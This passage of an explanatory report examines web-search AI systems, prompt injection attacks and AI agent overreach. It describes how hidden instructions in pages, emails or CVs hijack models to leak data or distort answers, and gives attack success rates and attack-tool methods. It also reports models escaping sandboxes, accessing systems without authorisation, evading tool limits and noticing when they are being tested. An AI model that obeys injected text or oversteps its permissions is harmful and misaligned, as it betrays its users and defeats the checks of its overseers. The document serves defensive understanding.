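A system could instead distrust new pages for some time. This would have stopped the hot dog article for a while, but it would make answers about the news much worse. In Suzgun and colleagues' tests, chatbots answered 89 to 97 per cent of questions correctly with search and only 51 to 61 per cent without it. The reports that contained the answers were mostly less than a day old, so for these questions a waiting period would be almost as harmful as switching search off. A waiting period makes more sense for subjects where a delay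 does little harm, such as product recommendations, though promoters could still get around it by waiting.

### Declining to answer

If a system finds only weak evidence, it can say so. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3 often replied that it had no comment, whereas WebGPT almost always tried to answer. WebGPT was still truthful more often overall, but declining less often exposed it to bad pages on questions such as the one about wishes.

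GopherCite skipped a question when its answer scored below a threshold. Skipping 30 per cent of factual questions raised the share of good answers among the rest to about 90 per cent, but the threshold would not necessarily stop a planted page. The score reflected whether an answer was plausible and had a supporting quotation, and a well-written false page can provide both. A threshold based on the model's own confidence has a similar problem if conflicting evidence does not reliably lower that confidence.

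The state of the search results might be a better signal. Some search engines already warn people when a query leads to a data void, but inconsistently. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* suggests passing these warnings on to chatbots, and having search companies work with news organisations to publish reliable pages on topics that lack them. Publishing pages takes more work than showing a warning, but it gives the user an answer.

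Search tools would be much less useful if they refused to answer whenever they found only one source, because the only page with a small shop's opening hours may be the shop's own. The system can instead give the claim and name its source in the same sentence. An answer to Germain's question could have said that an article on his own website ranks him first, and that no other source confirms it.

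## Limiting harm from hostile pages and from the model's own actions

Naming the source of a claim does not help if text on the page changes the model's task. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes instructions for a language model into a web page, an email or a document, and a model that reads them follows them as if they came from its user. Germain's hot dog article only supplied false information, whereas an injected instruction might be to praise a product or to forward the user's private messages to a stranger.

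### One stream of text

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never uses the victim's chatbot and only has to put text where the system is likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and on applications they had built themselves.

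Instructions in a retrieved page can influence a language model because the program joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and the page into one text, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Labels can show where the page begins and ends, but they are tokens too, and nothing forces the model to treat the text between them differently. WebGPT's program could replace brackets that might make ordinary text look like a link, but no such substitution can remove every sentence that reads like a request.

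In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a website form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection, because they make no internal distinction between data and instructions. If a recruiter uses a model to score a CV, and the applicant has hidden a sentence in it telling the model to approve the application, the model receives both instructions in the same form.

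Greshake and colleagues describe several ways to deliver an injection. An attacker can publish a page and use search engine optimisation to get it retrieved, email someone whose assistant reads their mail, or get users to paste text copied from a website. They also found that text invisible to a human reader could affect the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, so users would not have spotted the injection by looking at the page before asking for a summary.

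### Spoiled answers and harmful actions

An injection can do harm even when the model uses no tool except search. Greshake and colleagues found that a compromised chatbot could summarise its search results wrongly, leave out certain sources, or run further searches for evidence that supported the attacker's claim. The last is a particular problem for a system that cites its sources, because every quotation could be genuine and every link could work even though the attacker had chosen which side of the question the model searched for.

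A user can still catch a corrupted answer by checking other sources, but actions such as sending a file or making a payment are often impossible to reverse. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes prompt injection as especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user, because an attacker can then use the model to steal the data.

Agents built into web browsers often have both abilities because they work in a browser where the user is already logged in to email and other accounts. Browsers normally follow the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026 and found that in four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong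 as Your Browser Agent* (2026). The security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to bypass their safeguards and leak login details, according to Mascellino's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (2026).

The damage an attacker can do depends on the agent's tools as well as on how easily an injection succeeds. An attacker who took complete control of WebGPT could make its answer worthless, but could not use it to read email or send payments.

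### Measured success rates

Developers differ in what they publish about injection. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared their documents from spring 2026. Anthropic reported results for four kinds of agent task and, for some of them, showed how the attack success rate grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks, in one setting. Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. The detailed figures therefore come mostly from Anthropic's tests of its own products.

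The system card for Opus 5 gives these results for the model with extended thinking (a setting in which it writes out reasoning before it acts):

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that worked, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Attempts that worked, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
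| Controlling a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards in the first two rows are probes that inspect tool output and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The browsing test used auto mode, Anthropic's strongest configuration, which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

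The zero in the last row led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The improvement is large, since attacks on Opus 4.8, its predecessor, worked 31.5 per cent of the time without safeguards. But 129 scenarios cannot establish that the success rate is zero. If attackers could break 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios within ten attempts, a test of this size would still produce no successful attacks about one time in twenty. Anthropic also designed the scenarios and ran them in its own product.

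A model can resist attacks well in one setting and poorly in another. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 failed to resist 0.45 per cent of attempts in the coding test and 29.7 per cent in the browsing test. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 failed to resist only 0.93 per cent in the same browsing test, so a more capable model is not necessarily more resistant.

A shared benchmark allows some comparison between companies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) held a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents, and the security company Gray Swan then built a benchmark from a further 28 scenarios, working with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several developers. It contains 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on more than one model. The goals include stealing private data, destroying data and making unintended payments. Anthropic ran the benchmark and reported the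 chance that an attacker succeeds at least once:

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Attacks on Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards, so safeguards cannot explain Claude's lead. But the attacks are a fixed set, and an attacker who studied one model could probably succeed against it more often.

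According to Anthropic, its newer model Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reported, but the company also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. The AI security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark includes successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings, but its claim is compatible with Anthropic's low rates of successful attacks. PromptArmor's scenarios are long business tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, which give an agent more material to read and more tools to misuse.

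Percentages from different tests cannot be ranked against one another, because each test has its own tasks and definition of success. The percentages can also measure different things. In the Opus 5 card alone, 0.56 per cent is the share of attempts that succeeded for an attacker that had trained on the same scenarios, 3.70 per cent is the share that succeeded in scenarios chosen so that the model always sees the attack, and 2.0 per cent is the chance that at least one of 15 tries with ready-made attacks succeeds. A developer can reasonably compare two models, or one model with and without a safeguard, on the same test.

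### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds grows in the same way as the chance that a long answer contains a faulty claim. For an attack that works 1 per cent of the time, it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ after *n* attempts:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 200 | 86.6% |

Real attempts are not independent, and the chance that at least one succeeds usually grows more slowly than it would if they were. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 when it controlled a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, one would almost certainly succeed long before the 200th. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and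 57.1 per cent with them.

The difference arises because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In the computer-control test of Opus 5, 0.54 per cent of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. If these successes had been spread at random, they would have occurred in about nine of the 14 scenarios. They all occurred in one, where the attack worked about 7.5 per cent of the time. The average rate greatly understates the risk in that scenario, which is the one a real attacker would look for, and overstates it in the other 13.

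Anthropic points out that its tests favour the attacker. A real attacker does not know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated failures make detection more likely. However, a hostile page can reach many people, so its publisher doesn't need to attack any one of them repeatedly. If 10,000 agents read the page and the attack works on 1 per cent of them, it succeeds about 100 times.

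### Training the model to resist

Developers can train a model on examples of prompt injection and reward it for continuing with the user's task. To get enough examples, they use automated tools that generate attacks and keep the ones that work. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology found that a larger collection of attacks can give worse protection, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026).

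Researchers ran two published attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each tool's attacks, then tested both copies with three new kinds of attack on 40 tasks already known to be vulnerable. In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 19 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and on 11 against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

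A gap of eight tasks could be chance, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. Their explanation is that once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it keeps reusing it in different words, so the model learns to resist thousands of versions of a few tricks. Both tools have a check meant to encourage variety, but it measures wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy it by changing capital letters.

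The training system PIPETTE sorts attacks by technique and gives its attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. Attackers who could revise their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 vulnerable tasks.

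Training adds nothing to the cost of each answer, but standard methods can teach an agent to stop whenever something looks suspicious, which defeats the attack but leaves the user's task undone. PIPETTE avoided this, at least when there was no attack. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86 per cent before.

### Filtering what comes in and what goes out

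A classifier can check text before the model acts on it, but how much this helps depends heavily on the classifier. Anthropic tested its own safeguards on older models in the browser, giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts at each scenario. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked 8.0 per cent of the time with no safeguards, 7.6 per cent with the original safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones.

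The simplest filters block known phrases. David C warns against relying on them, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. A filter that uses a language model can recognise more variations. However, *Beyond guardrails*, by the software company Red Hat, argues that a small model will miss instructions that only a larger one can decode, such as those hidden in a puzzle. A filter as capable as the main model would catch more, but it would make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat regards filters as a safety net for known attacks.

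Detectors can also raise false alarms and discard useful information. PromptGuard, a detector in the PIPETTE experiments, discards any email or document that it flags. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent completed the user's task only 16.19 per cent of the time, because the discarded documents also contained information the agent needed. On a research question, discarding a page can remove the only good source. A more careful system would delete only the suspicious passage, but it would have to identify exactly where the instruction begins and ends.

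Anthropic's auto mode checks both incoming text and the model's proposed actions. If each check missed 5 per cent of attacks and their mistakes were independent, only 0.25 per cent would get past both. More would get through if the two checks tended to miss the same attacks. The action classifier can block a suspicious payment without identifying the text that prompted it, but it can do little about an answer distorted by a hostile page, because writing an answer is what the model is supposed to do.

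### Asking the user

A program can pause before a risky step and ask the user to approve it. The decision then rests with the user, who alone knows what they wanted, and the program doesn't need to recognise an injection. But Anthropic acknowledges that constant requests tire people and make them look less carefully at what they approve, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026).

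Asking the user to confirm every action works especially poorly in web research, because an agent may open dozens of pages for one report and nobody will examine each request. Confirmation is more practical for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message or submitting a form. The request should show exactly what the agent will send and to whom, because "Continue with the booking?" would not reveal that a prompt injection had changed the recipient.

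### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Training, filters and confirmation all leave the model free to choose an action after reading a hostile page. Another approach is to design the system so that the page cannot influence which actions the system takes. David C describes 2025 work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. Their system, CaMeL, uses two language models and an ordinary program that stands between them and the tools.

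Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a museum's opening hours on its website and email them to Anna. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The first model reads only the user's request. It writes a short piece of code that opens the museum's page, extracts the opening hours, looks up Anna in the user's contacts and sends her the hours.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the code one line at a time.
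3. When the code needs something from the page, a second model reads the page and returns the hours. This model has no tools, so it cannot send or open anything.
4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. It marks the hours as coming from the museum's website and Anna's address as coming from the user's contacts.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with a set of security rules. It could refuse, for example, to send a private document to an address that came from a web page.

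If the museum's page contained an instruction to forward the user's messages, the second model might be fooled by it. But that model can only return a value for the opening hours, and the first model has already written the code and never sees the page. Protection against forwarding the messages therefore does not depend on either model recognising the attack.

Anna could still receive the wrong hours, because CaMeL protects the choice of actions, but a page can still influence the text that the second model returns. The method also works best for tasks whose steps can be planned in advance. A research agent usually chooses its next search based on what it has just read, as Search-R1 did when it found the singer's name and then looked up her birthplace. Code written beforehand can include a step such as "search for the name you find", but it cannot cover every direction an open-ended investigation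 might take. Someone also has to write the security rules, and strict rules will block some legitimate requests.

David C highlights a simpler rule from a social media discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant that has read a stranger's email should not be able to do anything the stranger couldn't. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, the person who proposed the rule admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". WebGPT comes close to following it, because anyone who writes a web page can already search Bing and open links.

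### Whether the problem can go away

David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one parameterised queries provided for SQL injection. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to assume that some attacks will succeed, use ordinary software to limit what an agent can do, keep records of its tool calls, and investigate failed calls, which may come from an attacker still refining an attack. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk.

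The low rates for Opus 5 came later, and they weaken this argument more in practice than in theory. An attack that fails thousands of times in a row is much less attractive to a criminal. But the model still receives the page and the user's request in one stream, and even a test with no successful attacks doesn't show how it will respond to an untried technique. CaMeL's guarantee is different because ordinary software enforces it, but it covers only what the security rules cover.

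SQL injection appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without adequate protection. David C also expects a similar wave of break-ins if developers add language models to most applications before designing those applications to account for prompt injection.

### When nobody has attacked the model

An agent can also do harm on its own. Nakano and colleagues considered this risk in 2021, when they gave WebGPT live access to the web during and after training. Their example was a model that could fill in forms, which might edit a Wikipedia page to support its answer and then cite that page. None of the human demonstrators would have done this, but if the model happened to do it, the reward model would score the answer as well supported, and reinforcement learning would make the behaviour more likely.

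Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low because its commands gave it no way to edit a page, and its abilities seemed far below what it would need to get around that limit. More capable models might get around it. The researchers therefore argued that the more capable a system is, the stronger the evidence of its safety should be before developers give it web access, even for training. They suggested tripwire tests, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave so that developers can catch the tendency early.

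By 2026, developers were reporting such behaviour on real systems. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests.

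These were tests of hacking ability, where a model has a reason to look for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers cases closer to ordinary web use. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own page-fetching tool. In another group of cases, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local government agencies.

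Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier incidents. It withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders cannot easily check its assessment. Even minor cases are relevant to the argument about WebGPT. The form is an example of the kind of access that Nakano and colleagues chose to leave out, and the evasion of the fetching tool's limits shows that a restricted set of tools may let a model do more than its designers intended.

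### Testing for overreach and preventing it

Anthropic has since run something like the tripwire tests that Nakano and colleagues proposed. It gave models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment that is meant to confine a program. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without leaving it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in the following shares of scenarios:

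| Model | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Exame reports lower figures for Siren, a similar Anthropic evaluation published in November 2026. Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 per cent, and the newest models in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. Both sets of results improved greatly over a few months. The tests were designed to tempt the models and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so they do not estimate how often an agent oversteps in everyday use. Models made fewer attempts to get around the rules of the environment when those rules were stated explicitly, which suggests that some of the behaviour came from unclear permission.

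Instructions alone are still a weak barrier. Exame reports that Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that a model's behaviour is not a security control, and that an agent may try another route when it meets an obstacle. The company recommends restricting network access to the destinations that a task needs. This is easy for an agent that works with one company's database, but much harder for one researching an unfamiliar question, because nobody knows in advance which sites it will need.

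A developer can instead let the agent read widely and restrict what it can send. The program could allow page requests to any site but block forms, uploads and logins except on approved sites. Page requests can still leak private information, because the website receives the address the agent requests, and an agent that can compose its own addresses can put private information in them. WebGPT could only follow links that were already on a page, which mostly prevented this, although its search queries still went to Bing.

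These restrictions work against both injection and overreach because they don't depend on why the model chose an action. Tests of the model's behaviour, such as tripwires, are harder to interpret because they give less evidence of safety if the model can recognise them. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.
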